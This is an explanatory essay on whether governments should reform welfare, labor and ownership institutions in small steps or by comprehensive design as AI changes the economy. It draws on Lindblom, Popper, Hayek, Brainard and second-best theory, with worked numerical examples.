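# Incremental and Comprehensive Reform of Welfare, Labor and Ownership Institutions under Rapid AI Change

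## What do incremental and comprehensive reform mean, and why does AI revive the dispute?

Governments can reform their institutions incrementally, by adjusting what exists in small steps and judging each step by its results, or comprehensively, by drawing up one design and changing many institutions to fit it. Political scientists have argued over the choice since the 1950s, and advances in artificial intelligence have revived the argument. OpenAI wrote in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that on the way to superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at all kinds of tasks), "incremental policy updates won't be enough". A few months earlier, the economist Martha Gimbel had argued in The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* that the United States should repair its existing unemployment insurance instead of building new programs for AI.

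### Welfare, labor and ownership institutions

The dispute concerns welfare, labor and ownership institutions, and all of them lean on wages today.

Unemployment insurance is a welfare institution that makes temporary payments to people who have lost a job. The payments are usually proportional to past earnings, so a person needs a history of wages to get much from them. Social Security, the US public pension, also bases its benefits on past earnings. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) point out in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that people who go without work for several years collect fewer earnings credits, and so receive smaller pensions unless Congress adjusts the formula.

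Governments also raise much of their revenue from wages. Global Government Forum's *AI's displacement of workers necessitates 'ambitious fiscal innovation', says US think tank* reports that about three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor. RAND's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* puts the share at 84 percent for 2024, but it counts payroll tax and all individual income tax, including tax on dividends and capital gains. In Britain, income tax and national insurance contributions brought in 42 percent of tax revenue in 2024/25, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. Analysts at Brookings worry that AI could shrink this revenue just when safety nets need it most.

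ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, does not share this worry. It calculated that labor's share of income would have to drop from 57 to roughly 52 percent in a single year to push US tax revenue below its starting level, and that economic growth would make up the loss a year later. Over the past 73 years, the share has fallen by an average of 0.1 percent a year. But the calculation covers total revenue in a growing economy, not whether revenue would keep pace with what displaced workers need. In RAND's simulations, by contrast, higher corporate profits did not fully replace the lost taxes on labor unless corporate tax rates rose significantly.

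Labor institutions set the terms on which people work. They include rules on hiring, dismissal and pay, collective bargaining, and the benefits that employers attach to a job. Strikers win concessions because their employer loses output, so strikes work only while employers need the labor. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) describes the fear that democracy and the welfare state flourished partly because workers had this leverage, and might not outlast it. As a reason to doubt this, the paper points out that nearly every developed country already maintains large transfers to people whose labor has little market value, above all the elderly. Many American workers also depend on their jobs for health insurance, and Dynan and colleagues expect that a large fall in employment would end much of that coverage.

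Ownership institutions determine who holds the assets that earn income and who receives the returns. A familiar example is the workplace retirement account, through which many employees buy shares out of their pay. Someone with no wage to save from has no obvious way to acquire such assets, and ownership is already unequal. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites Gini coefficients for the United States of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies. A coefficient of 0 means everyone has the same amount, and 1 means one person has everything.

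### Two approaches, and three things people confuse

Incremental reform means changing existing institutions in small steps and judging the results of each step before taking the next. Comprehensive reform means changing many connected institutions according to one design made in advance.

The contrast goes back to *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, an essay by the political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959). He imagined an official in charge of inflation policy. A thorough official might list all the related values in order of importance (full employment, reasonable business profit, protection of small savings and so on) and then rate every possible outcome by how well it served them. Lindblom called this the "root" method. He contrasted it with a "branch" method, which the economist John Kay summarizes as building out from the current situation by small degrees. An official using this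 method usually considers only policies that differ a little from those in force. Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation* explains that this reduces both the number of options and the amount of investigation.

In political argument, "comprehensive" tends to suggest sudden and irrevocable change, while "incremental" suggests slow and cautious change. These uses mix three questions that are better kept separate: how many parts change at once, how fast they change, and whether anyone may revise the design along the way.

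A broad plan can move very slowly. In 1983 Congress changed Social Security's payroll taxes, the taxation of its benefits and the age at which people receive a full pension, which has since risen from 65 to 67 over several decades. Within that single program, the law was a staged plan, meaning a comprehensive design that a government introduces in parts over time. The Great Society, President Lyndon Johnson's social programs of the 1960s, was broad and fast. According to Australian Book Review's review of *Gradual*, a book on incremental policy, the Great Society's programs for poor children stalled because officials made big changes too quickly to build support or test their assumptions about cause and effect.

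Small steps vary in speed just as much. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US program for workers who lose their jobs because of international trade, has changed slowly. Congress created it in 1962 and has modified it many times since. It came to offer training, longer unemployment benefits and, for workers aged 50 and over, wage insurance, which temporarily makes up part of the loss when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Central banks adjust much faster. They often change interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point, then review new data before meeting again some weeks later.

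Government ownership has recently grown by quick, small steps too. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, counts 30 deals worth $27 billion through which the US administration has invested in strategic industries since January 2025, including investments in Intel and U.S. Steel. Various federal agencies completed the deals independently, at a rate of about one every two and a half weeks. Quick, small deals like these amount to incremental reform only if someone judges how one investment has turned out before making the next.

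A design's openness to revision is also separate from its size. Lecture notes in the University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?* recommend building measures of success and scheduled reviews into a program, and keeping future options open. A comprehensive plan can have all of these features, which a small step may lack. Some small steps are also hard to reverse, whatever their designers intended. Dynan and colleagues observe that a president and a narrow majority in Congress can raise or lower a tax rate, but that acquiring or giving up ownership stakes meets larger political and legal obstacles. For example, giving every newborn a few hundred dollars' worth of shares is cheap, but its reversal cost (what it takes to undo a reform that has failed) may be high, because a later government would have to take property away from families. A much larger increase in the tax on capital would be easier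 to repeal.

OpenAI asks for wide-ranging reform and leaves the design open. The company rejects small updates as insufficient, but it presents its own ideas as exploratory, "not as a comprehensive or final set of recommendations".

### The policies people propose

Much of the argument depends on the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. If AI raises that share, policies that tax or top up wages will apply to a smaller part of national income, which is why several of the best-known proposals would give people income from a source other than wages.

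A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying each person $15,000 a year, slightly less than the US poverty line for someone living alone, would cost more than $5 trillion a year. That is nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defense and interest on the debt.

Universal basic capital gives every person income-earning assets, such as shares in an index fund or in AI companies. The owners live off the dividends, and the state may limit their right to sell the assets.

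A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to dividends or public spending. Alaska's Permanent Fund, which holds about $91 billion, has collected surplus oil revenue since 1976 and paid residents a dividend since 1982. According to Schena, the dividend was more than $3,200 a person in 2022 and $1,200 in 2026. Norway uses its fund to pay for public services instead. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reported that OpenAI's proposals included a public wealth fund for the United States.

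Each of these policies can be incremental or comprehensive, depending on how it is designed and introduced. Alaska's reform was incremental because it added a fund and a dividend to existing institutions. Dynan and colleagues suggest that the federal government could begin with modest purchases of shares and expand them if the capital share rises. A basic income that replaced most existing benefits would be comprehensive, because it would change the treatment of pensioners, disabled people, parents and the unemployed all at once.

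### What AI changes

Most of the decline in labor's share of U.S. income came before today's AI and must have other causes. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, traces labor's share of nonfarm business income from 66.2 percent in late 1960 to 53.7 percent in early 2026. Most of that drop occurred before 2010, and the share has stayed mostly between 54 and 57 percent since. By the second quarter of 2026 the share was 52.8 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Employee compensation, a different measure, was 49.6 percent of the whole economy's gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

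The concern about AI is that it could turn a slow decline into a steep one. Growiec and colleagues explain how with a simple model of production:

*Y* = *F*(*K*, *G*(*H*, *AI*))

Here *Y* is output and *K* is physical capital, including computers and robots as well as ordinary machines and buildings. *G* is the thinking that directs the machines, which can come from human work (*H*), AI, or both. Machines and thinking are complements, meaning that more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

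Wages depend on how human work and AI combine in *G*. If AI remains a tool that people have to operate, human work stays scarce, and labor keeps a stable share of income however much AI there is. If AI can perform only some essential tasks alone, the others still require people and limit output. Once AI can perform every essential task alone, human work becomes replaceable, and the scarce factor is the physical capital that AI runs on. That capital's share of income then rises gradually toward 100 percent. Wages stop being the main way people receive income, and capital is far more concentrated than the ability to work.

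Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave market structure and people's preferences unspecified, so their model shows the directions of change but not their timing or size. They also describe AI's economic effects so far as disappointing, except in narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing.

Even so, the model helps explain why the two camps fail to engage with each other's arguments. If AI stays a tool, most displaced workers can find other jobs, wages continue to fund the welfare state, and repairing unemployment insurance piece by piece may well be enough. But if AI replaces human work, pension credits, bargaining power and household saving weaken together because they all depend on wages, so repairing one institution does little for the others.

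Nobody knows which of these futures will happen. Dynan and colleagues analyze four scenarios but decline to assign them probabilities. The scenarios range from a mild one, in which AI raises everyone's income by the same proportion, to a harsh one, in which the number of workers falls by 6 percent and all the additional income goes to capital owners in the top fifth of the distribution. Schena reports that about 200 economists and computer scientists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a letter in July 2026 warning that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". The signatories thought it could bring large-scale job displacement as well as major gains in living standards.

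### A test for both approaches

Because so much is unknown, any reform will contain mistakes, and so will any decision to wait. The useful test for either approach is whether governments find and correct mistakes before they cause lasting harm.

Governments can fail this test by doing too little. Dynan and colleagues give the example of the "China shock", the damage that a surge of Chinese imports did to American manufacturing towns. Much of the policy discussion came only after many of the consequences were deeply entrenched. They add that if AI's gains go mainly to capital owners, waiting for proof could let vested interests grow strong enough to rule out some policies.

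A government can also fail by building a mistake into a large plan. Research cited by Dynan and colleagues found that replacing existing benefits with a basic income would give a much larger share of the money to households with no children, elderly or disabled members. A government that discovered this only after closing its disability program would have to rebuild the program while the people who relied on it had less than they needed.

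National statistics can miss lasting harm. Gimbel cites a study by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross of American telephone operators, whose jobs were automated in the last century. The operators who held those jobs when the machines arrived suffered, but later cohorts of workers went into other occupations and did not. A government that watched only total employment would not have noticed the harm to the existing operators.

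## Why might reform by small steps beat a full plan?

The main argument for small steps is that they make mistakes easier to find. The philosopher of science Karl Popper made this argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1944) and *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), which he wrote while fascism was overrunning Europe.

Popper contrasted "piecemeal social engineering", which changes one institution at a time to reduce a specific evil such as unemployment or disease, with "utopian social engineering", which remakes the whole of society to fit a blueprint. Alexander (2024) points out in *The Open Society as an Enemy* that Popper did not object to blueprints for single institutions and used unemployment insurance as an example.

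### Finding out which change did what

Popper wanted reformers to work as scientists do, by proposing something, testing it and dropping what fails. Econlib's *fine tuning policy* quotes his description of a piecemeal reformer "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved". This comparison is useful only if the reformer can tell what caused the results.

A government can learn more about what each reform does by introducing reforms one at a time. Suppose it lengthens unemployment benefits, cuts payroll taxes and introduces wage insurance in the same year, and employment then falls. The longer benefits may have led some people to put off taking a job, or the tax cut may have helped while something else did more harm. There are eight possible combinations of three reforms, including having none, and the government has seen only two of them, none and all three. With ten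 reforms there are 1,024 combinations. If the government had introduced its three reforms two years apart, it would have seen four combinations and learned roughly what each reform added to the ones before.

Making one reform at a time isolates each reform's effect only if little else changes meanwhile. If firms adopt much more capable AI between one reform and the next, a before-and-after comparison mixes the effects of the reform and the AI, however small the reform was. A small step still leaves fewer possible explanations for a change in outcomes than a large package does.

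Popper also thought that utopian plans keep planners from learning which policies are failing. Rebuilding a society disrupts many people's lives for a long time, and planners need enough power to override those who resist. Planners with that much power tend to punish criticism, so people stop reporting failures to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes a related problem that Popper called the "human factor". No institution fully controls the people in it, so their behavior upsets the plan, and planners end up trying to change people to suit the institutions.

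Popper's argument is weaker against comprehensive reform in a democracy. Congress could redesign the whole American welfare system without censoring the press or jailing opponents, and people who lost benefits would complain loudly. A milder version of his worry remains, because ministers who have staked their careers on a design have reason to discount bad news about it.

The line between piecemeal and utopian reform can also be hard to draw. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper himself counted at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal when he wrote the two books. Cornelissen (2014) argues in *Politics between philosophy and polemics* that engineering is about choosing means, and that Popper's strict separation of facts from decisions left him no good account of how people can reason about ends. This matters for AI because people disagree about whether a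 society in which few adults need to work would be a disaster or an achievement, and comparing expected with actual results cannot settle the disagreement. Popper's partial answer was that governments should concentrate on reducing suffering, because people agree more readily about misery than about happiness.

### What planners cannot know

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave another reason to distrust large plans in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local and short-lived, such as which machine is idle or which employee can do more than her job title suggests. No ministry can collect it all, and much of it would be out of date by the time it arrived. Hayek argued that prices convey some of this knowledge. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economize on it without having to know why it is scarce.

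Soviet planners lacked much of this local knowledge. Alexander retells two stories from a BBC documentary. Funeral directors received coffin quotas based on forecasts of deaths, so if the plan called for 1,000 coffins and 800 people died, the directors still had to make the other 200. Planners also judged factories by how much raw material they used, and by 1957 Nikita Khrushchev was complaining that sofas kept getting bigger and chandeliers had become heavy enough to pull themselves out of the ceiling.

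Hayek's argument about local knowledge counts heavily against a central plan for who should do which job, but much less against a universal basic income, though both are comprehensive reforms. Officials who design a national retraining scheme for displaced clerks have to guess which employers will be hiring, and where. They don't need to guess this to send everyone the same check, because the recipients decide what to do with the money. Hayek himself accepted that a state could guarantee its citizens a minimum income.

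In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the philosopher Gerald Gaus illustrates the problem of knowledge with a landscape on which every point is a possible set of social institutions. Similar sets lie close together, and the height of a point shows how just a society with those institutions would be. People can judge the heights near them fairly well, because a society slightly different from their own would work in mostly familiar ways. They judge distant heights badly, because institutions affect one another and an error in predicting how one would work spreads to the predictions about the rest.

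Reformers may have to choose between improving current institutions in small steps and pursuing a much better arrangement that they understand poorly. Pursuing that arrangement may make society less just at first. Gaus objects that the people living through this period would bear real injustices for the sake of an arrangement that may prove unattainable or no better.

Alexander uses nearly the same landscape, taken from evolutionary biology, to reach the opposite conclusion. Someone who only steps uphill will stop at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse even though much higher ground exists elsewhere. Alexander thinks Popper offered a false choice between fixing problems one at a time and rebuilding everything. He recommends "multifaceted social engineering", in which a government tackles connected problems together and accepts some temporary losses. His examples are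 the New Deal and the reforms of Clement Attlee's postwar British government.

Alexander agrees with Popper that nobody knows enough to redesign a whole society, but he rejects Popper's reason. Popper said that planners lack the knowledge because they lack the experience, which leaves open the possibility that they could gain that experience by trying. Alexander replies that the Soviet Union tried very hard and failed. The remaining dispute is about whether a government should change several connected institutions together, perhaps four or five. Whether that is worth the risk depends on how many reforms are complementary, meaning that they are worth more together than separately.

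Fast progress in AI makes it harder for supporters of both small steps and a full plan to judge which institutions would work well, because the conditions those institutions depend on are changing. What officials know about arrangements similar to current ones comes from an economy in which most adults could sell their labor. If that stops being true, current institutions may work less well, and officials will know less about them and similar alternatives than Gaus assumed.

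### Lindblom's method, applied to unemployment benefits

Popper, Hayek and Gaus were mainly concerned with the limits of what reformers can know. Lindblom described how officials manage despite those limits, using what he called the branch method, or "successive limited comparisons".

If call centers in an American state began to replace their staff with AI, the legislature might ask an official what to do about unemployment insurance. The state's insurance replaces about half of a worker's pay for up to 26 weeks.

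She starts from the existing program and considers a few policies close to it. The state could pay benefits for 30 weeks instead of 26, or replace 55 percent of earnings instead of 50. She does not consider abolishing the program or replacing it with a basic income.

Under the root method, a policymaker would first decide how much income security matters compared with the incentive to work. She probably couldn't, and reform by small steps doesn't require it. She only has to decide whether four more weeks of support are worthwhile if some people will probably take longer to find a job as a result. In making that decision, she chooses a policy and weighs her values at the same time. Means and ends also overlap, because the extra weeks are a means to a better match between workers and jobs, but they also let a family pay its rent, which is valuable in itself.

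She relies on comparisons for evidence rather than a general theory of the labor market. She looks at what happened when the state last lengthened its benefits, and at a neighboring state that already pays for 30 weeks.

The official's analysis leaves a lot out, including the effect on pension credits and the state's other programs. According to the University of Utah notes on Lindblom's essay, the branch method neglects important outcomes, alternatives and values. Lindblom thought a political system could tolerate these gaps because nearly every important interest has a "watchdog". If the official overlooks pensions, an organization of retirees will object, and she will have to bargain with it. Lindblom called this partisan mutual adjustment. *Assessing incrementalism* quotes his claim that it can take in more of a society's values than "any attempt at intellectual comprehensiveness".

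The official can't show that 30 weeks is the best length, so she settles for agreement. The unions support the extension because they think it is fair. The retailers support it because people with benefits keep shopping. The two groups don't need to share an objective to back the same policy.

A year later she checks how many people used the extra weeks and how many of them found work. The state then moves to 34 weeks, goes back to 26 or tries something else, and she repeats the process. Each round tests the prediction she made in the last one. If the extension was a mistake, it added only four weeks, and the legislature can let it lapse.

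Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, separates two claims in Lindblom's work. The first is that the root method, or comprehensive analysis, is beyond people's abilities, and the second is that officials should use small steps instead. He finds that the criticism of the root method has stood up well. But the fact that nobody can follow the root method in full does not by itself show that small steps give good results. In the example, the results depend heavily on whether each affected group has a watchdog. Retirees and retailers have organizations, but freelance translators who never qualified for unemployment insurance may not, and the people whom AI will displace in three years' time don't yet know who they are.

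### How large should a step be?

Lindblom had no formula for the size of a step. The economist William Brainard derived one in *Uncertainty and the Effectiveness of Policy* (1967).

Suppose a government wants to raise the weekly income of displaced workers by a target amount *y*, say $100. It pays them a benefit of *x* dollars, and each dollar of benefit raises their income by *b* dollars. Officials don't know *b*. It could be below 1, because some recipients will lose other benefits, or above 1, because some will use the money to travel to interviews and find work sooner. Let *m* be the mean of *b* and *v* its variance, a measure of how uncertain the officials are. If they want to make the average squared miss as small as possible, they have to minimize

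E[(*y* − *bx*)²] = (*y* − *mx*)² + *vx*²

On the right, (*y* − *mx*)² is the squared gap between the target and the average result. The amount *vx*² is the extra error that comes from not knowing *b*, and it grows with the size of the payment. Setting the derivative with respect to *x* to zero gives the best payment:

*x* = *my* / (*m*² + *v*)

If *m* is 1 and the officials are certain, so that *v* is 0, they should pay the full $100. If *v* is 0.25, they should pay $80. That leaves an average shortfall of $20, but it cuts the expected squared miss from 2,500 to 2,000 compared with paying the full $100, because a smaller payment reduces the error that comes from their uncertainty.

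The formula covers a single decision, but officials can easily apply it to a series of them. If the $80 payment raises incomes by only $60, they can infer that *b* is about 0.75 and that they need to pay about $133. This inference works only if nothing else changed workers' incomes in the meantime. Fast AI progress makes such other changes more likely, which is also a problem for Popper's method.

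Brainard's result depends on assuming that a $20 shortfall is as bad as a $20 excess. For a family close to eviction, the shortfall is much worse, so the best payment is higher.

His paper also contains an argument for using several programs at once. If wage insurance has the same mean and variance as the benefit, and errors in the two programs are unrelated, the government does best by spending about $44 on each, or $89 in total. The expected squared miss then falls from 2,000 to about 1,100. The government gets closer to the target with less risk, for the same reason that investors spread their money over several shares. Popper thought that reforming one institution at a time served both safety and learning, because, as Alexander explains, a mistake in a single institution leaves the rest of society intact. In this example, however, adding a second program reduces risk but makes it harder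 to tell which program worked.

Another result counts against caution. In *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (2002), the economist Ulf Söderström studied a central bank that does not know how persistent inflation is, meaning how much of this year's inflation will carry over into the next. He found that the best response for such a bank can be stronger than for one that does know. Uncertainty about persistence matters more when more inflation remains, so the bank has a reason to remove more of it.

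The same reasoning applies to displacement. Suppose a program leaves an amount *z* of need unmet. If officials know that half of it will persist into next year, next year's squared gap is 0.25*z*². If they instead think that either 10 or 90 percent will persist, with equal chances, the expected squared gap is 0.41*z*². The average persistence is the same, but the uncertainty raises the expected squared gap by 64 percent.

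Officials facing AI would not know how well existing programs would work for the people it displaces, which favors smaller steps, or how long those people would stay displaced, which favors larger ones. No general theorem establishes which uncertainty matters more. In Volker Wieland's work on central banks that learn from their own decisions (2000), bold moves produce clearer evidence, but the best policy was still fairly cautious in most of the cases he examined. None of these models accounts for the difficulty of reversing a policy. If officials cannot take back a payment or a grant of shares, they have a further reason to start small.

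### When do small steps stop working?

In *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* (1964), the political scientist Yehezkel Dror worried that Lindblom's method gave officials a respectable excuse for avoiding change. He thought the method was sound only if present policy gave broadly satisfactory results, the problems stayed much the same over time, and so did the means of dealing with them. Rapid AI change could end all three conditions, though probably not at the same time.

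The assumption that future problems will resemble past ones looks the most fragile. American unemployment insurance is meant for people who will soon work again, and officials can learn from past layoffs as long as AI moves people from one occupation to another. In the extreme case that Growiec and colleagues model, AI performs every essential task and the demand for human work does not come back. Officials still choosing between 26 and 30 weeks of benefits would then be adjusting a program for temporary job loss when the loss was permanent. Wage insurance would also fail, because it tops up the pay of people who have found another job.

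Continuity in the available policy tools would probably end later. The government's main tools, taxes on wages and benefits tied to past wages, weaken gradually as labor's share of income falls, and that share has moved slowly so far. Possible replacements, such as public ownership of AI companies, have a short history, so there are few of the similar cases that the branch method needs for comparison. Officials can learn something from Alaska's dividend, but that program distributes oil money to supplement wages, not replace them.

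Whether present policy meets Dror's condition of being satisfactory depends on who is judging. Dror had in mind policymakers and the social groups they rely on. A program can satisfy them for years while failing people with little influence, so the condition may appear to hold long after it has stopped holding for displaced workers.

Even if all three conditions failed, a comprehensive plan might not succeed. Planners also understand unfamiliar problems badly, so everything Popper and Gaus wrote about ignorance would apply to them with more force. Dror's *Strategies for Administrative Reform* (1970) treats whether reform should be incremental or innovative, narrow or comprehensive, and balanced or shock-oriented as separate decisions, rather than as one choice between two packages. It adds a further decision about how much risk a government is willing to accept.

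### Looking wide and stepping fast

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed a compromise between small steps and a full plan in *Mixed-Scanning* (1967). He objected that incrementalism favors the powerful, because it relies on bargaining among existing interests, and that a series of small steps can drift without direction. He wanted governments to survey the whole field roughly and study only the worrying parts closely. This works like a weather satellite with two cameras, one covering the whole sky in little detail and the other zooming in on whatever looks unusual.

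Etzioni also separated fundamental decisions, which set a direction, from the incremental decisions that follow them. For instance, US defense spending roughly doubled as a share of national output at the start of the Korean War, then moved within a narrow range for several years. Anyone who studied only the later budgets would see small adjustments and miss the earlier decision that explains them.

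For an AI economy, Etzioni's wide camera might be a review of taxes, benefits, pensions and ownership together every two or three years. It could reveal that payroll tax revenue, pension credits and unemployment coverage were all shrinking for the same reason. Agencies that each studied only their own program might miss the connection. Etzioni gave no exact rule for how often to take the wide view or how alarming a finding must be to justify a fundamental decision, and both questions are hard to answer when AI is changing quickly.

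In *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), Lindblom replied to his critics that a rapid series of small steps can transform a society sooner than a large reform that comes once in a generation. For example, a tax that rises by half a percentage point every quarter is 20 points higher after ten years. Small steps also provoke less opposition, because each one puts less at stake. Lindblom blamed slow change in the United States on the many people who can veto a proposal, and they can block a small step as well as a large one.

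This answers Dror only if governments actually take the steps. *Lindblom's lament* points out that Lindblom spent his career criticizing attempts to work out the best policy afresh whenever conditions change, but gave very little attention to the option of doing nothing. Institutions and individuals both have a strong tendency to keep the status quo, so a government that rejects a comprehensive plan may end up with no reform at all instead of the quick series of adjustments Lindblom had in mind. Speed also depends on the whole reform cycle, including evaluation. A government that acts every quarter but evaluates every five years takes most of its steps without knowing what the previous ones did.

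In the same essay, Lindblom conceded that partisan mutual adjustment worked for ordinary policy questions but poorly for a few very large ones, including the distribution of wealth and the powers of corporations. He thought business had so much influence over what people consider reasonable that these questions were hardly ever bargained over. An official can expect unions and retailers to argue over four more weeks of benefits, but she has much less reason to expect a fair argument over who should own the machines.

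## Which reforms have to be made together?

Some reforms do harm unless a second reform accompanies them. *The General Theory of Second Best* (Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, 1956) gives the classic explanation. The paper deals with taxes, tariffs and monopolies, but its explanation applies to other institutions too.

### Repairing one fault among several

A perfectly efficient economy would satisfy several conditions, one of which is that every product sells for exactly what it costs to make another unit. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that when an economy violates several of these conditions, restoring one of them does not necessarily improve it. Correcting one violation while another remains can leave people worse off, because the two may have been partly cancelling each other out.

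*Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (Lipsey, 2007) summarizes an example from the original paper on second best, in which a small country produces one good and imports two. Suppose the country makes bread, and its tariff on imported sugar is stuck at 20 percent. The best tariff on the other import depends on how people use it. If it is tea, the government should subsidize it, because people who buy more tea also buy more sugar, which the tariff discourages. If it is butter, the tariff should be above 20 percent, because people eat butter with bread and already buy too much untaxed bread. If the import competes with both bread and sugar, the best tariff is somewhere between 0 and 20 percent. The best tariff is not zero in any of these cases, but it would be if the government could also abolish the sugar tariff.

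Whether a tax on the use of AI makes sense similarly depends on what will happen to the tax on wages. In an economy with no other taxes, an AI tax would be wasteful because it would discourage firms from using a cheaper way to produce things. But if the government taxes wages at 30 percent and cannot stop, firms have a tax reason to replace people with AI even where the AI does the job no better, and a modest tax on AI would reduce that bias. If the government later shifted its taxes away from wages, the AI tax would become wasteful again.

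The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that officials who can't tell how faults interact should still follow the ordinary rules. He assumed that each further departure from a rule does more harm than the last, so a departure in an unknown direction risks losing more than it could gain. Lipsey replied that harm need not grow in this way, and that in one standard model it does so only up to a point. A later paper, *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey 2012), restated his view that the effect of a policy change varies with its context.

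None of this is an argument for redesigning everything. To calculate the best combination of policies, planners would need a model of every fault in the economy and how it affects the others, and Lipsey thinks no such model exists. He also argues that when technology is changing unpredictably, economists can't define the most efficient use of resources until the results are known. He therefore recommends that officials make piecemeal changes fitted to particular situations and watch for side effects in apparently unrelated areas.

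### Two reforms that lose separately and gain together

Lipsey and Lancaster showed that reforms can interact. The interaction that matters most for choosing between incremental and comprehensive reform is complementarity, which Milgrom and Roberts (1994) described in *Complementarities and Systems*. They define activities as complements if doing more of any one of them raises the return to doing more of the others.

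Suppose a government is considering two reforms. It could move taxes from wages to capital, and it could detach benefits such as health insurance from jobs. The table gives an invented score for how well society does each year under each combination.

| | Benefits attached to jobs | Benefits detached from jobs |
|---|---|---|
| **Taxes mainly on wages** | 10 | 6 |
| **Taxes mainly on capital** | 7 | 16 |

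If the government only shifts taxes from wages to capital, employers still have to buy insurance for everyone they hire, so the lower tax on wages creates few jobs, and the higher tax on capital discourages some investment. Detaching benefits from employment also fails on its own, because the state has to raise the tax on wages to pay for them, which makes people more expensive to employ. With both reforms, the state can pay for the benefits by taxing capital, and hiring becomes cheap.

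Milgrom and Roberts express complementarity as an inequality. Writing *f* for the score, *A* for the tax reform and *B* for the benefit reform, the two are complements if

*f*(*A* alone) − *f*(neither) ≤ *f*(both) − *f*(*B* alone)

Here the left side is 7 − 10 = −3 and the right side is 16 − 6 = 10, so the same tax reform subtracts 3 points if benefits stay attached to jobs and adds 10 if they don't.

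A government that accepts only steps that raise the score will stay at 10, because either reform alone lowers it. This is the local optimum that Alexander warned about. A staged plan can reach 16 by accepting a temporary loss. If the government changes taxes first, it scores 3 points below 10 each year until it detaches benefits, and 6 points above 10 each year after that. Two years between the reforms would lose 6 points, which the first full year after both reforms would make up.

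The government may never finish the plan. Milgrom and Roberts point out that poor results halfway through may lead people to reconsider and abandon it. If an abandoned plan leaves the country at 7 permanently, the chance of finishing must be more than one in three for the plan to have a better expected result than doing nothing. If the country can return to 10 with little loss, a much lower chance is enough.

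A government might also phase in both reforms together. If the effects scale smoothly, completing a fraction *t* of each reform gives a score of 10 − 7*t* + 13*t*². The 7 is the sum of the two separate losses, and the 13 comes from the interaction. The score falls to about 9.1 when the reforms are a quarter complete, returns to 10 just after the halfway point and then climbs to 16. The worst loss is about 1 point instead of 3, but an official who judged the plan by its first few steps would still conclude that it was failing.

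Coordination matters even when reforms might not go ahead. Suppose two agencies each have an even chance of carrying out their half of the plan. If their chances are independent, all four combinations are equally likely and the average score is 9.75, slightly worse than doing nothing. If they either both act or both hold back, the average is 13. In Brainard's model of uncertain policy, by contrast, two programs with unrelated errors were safer than one because they were different ways of doing the same thing, so one could make up for the other. Here, the reforms depend on each other. Milgrom and Roberts concluded, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Complementaries in the Age of the App* (2012), that "centrally directed change may be important for altering systems".

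Milgrom and Roberts draw their main evidence from large Japanese companies after the Second World War. These companies hardly ever dismissed permanent employees, and they recruited almost entirely from schools and universities. Each policy supported the other. Since no major company hired people in mid-career, a dismissed worker could not have found a comparable job, so workers needed a promise of security before they would commit to a company. Foreign companies that copied single features of the system often failed, though some that adopted many features at once did well. Milgrom and Roberts offer this as an interpretation and do not measure how strongly the policies reinforced each other.

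By 1994 they thought that changes in Japan's economy were undermining particular parts of the system, and that this might force the country to change many other parts. Welfare institutions that depend on wages could face the same difficulty. But some pairs of welfare reforms may not be complementary. Two reforms are complementary if one makes the other more valuable. To judge this, a government whose institutions have always been in the top left corner of the table has to estimate the other three scores from the experience of other places. Politicians have an incentive to claim that reforms are complementary, because this lets them attach unpopular proposals to popular ones.

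### Trying one part first

The scores in the table are certain, but a real government wouldn't know whether its plan would reach 16. *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) models a government that doesn't know how a large reform will turn out and must choose how quickly, and in what order, to introduce the parts. The argument for starting with one part is that the government may learn from it how the rest would go while the reform is still easy to reverse.

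A simplified version of their argument needs only a few numbers. A reform is equally likely to succeed or fail. Success is worth 10, undoing the whole reform costs 8, and undoing only the first part costs 2. If the government introduces everything at once, the expected value is

½ × 10 − ½ × 8 = 1

If it introduces the first part, learns from it whether the whole will work, and then either continues or turns back, the expected value is

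½ × 10 − ½ × 2 − *d* = 4 − *d*

where *d* is the cost of the delay. Going gradually is better if the delay costs less than 3, acting at once is better if it costs more, and at exactly 3 the two are equal.

For any probability of success *p*, with *C* as the cost of undoing the whole and *c* as the cost of undoing the first part, going gradually is better when

*d* < (1 − *p*)(*C* − *c*)

The gain from success does not appear in this condition because the government collects it either way. Large benefits therefore favor speed only if waiting means losing a lot of them.

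A gradual approach also makes more reforms worth trying. With these costs, introducing everything at once is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 44 percent. If delay does almost no harm, a government that can stop after the first part should try a reform with an 18 percent chance of success. Dewatripont and Roland similarly found that gradual packages may be easier to start.

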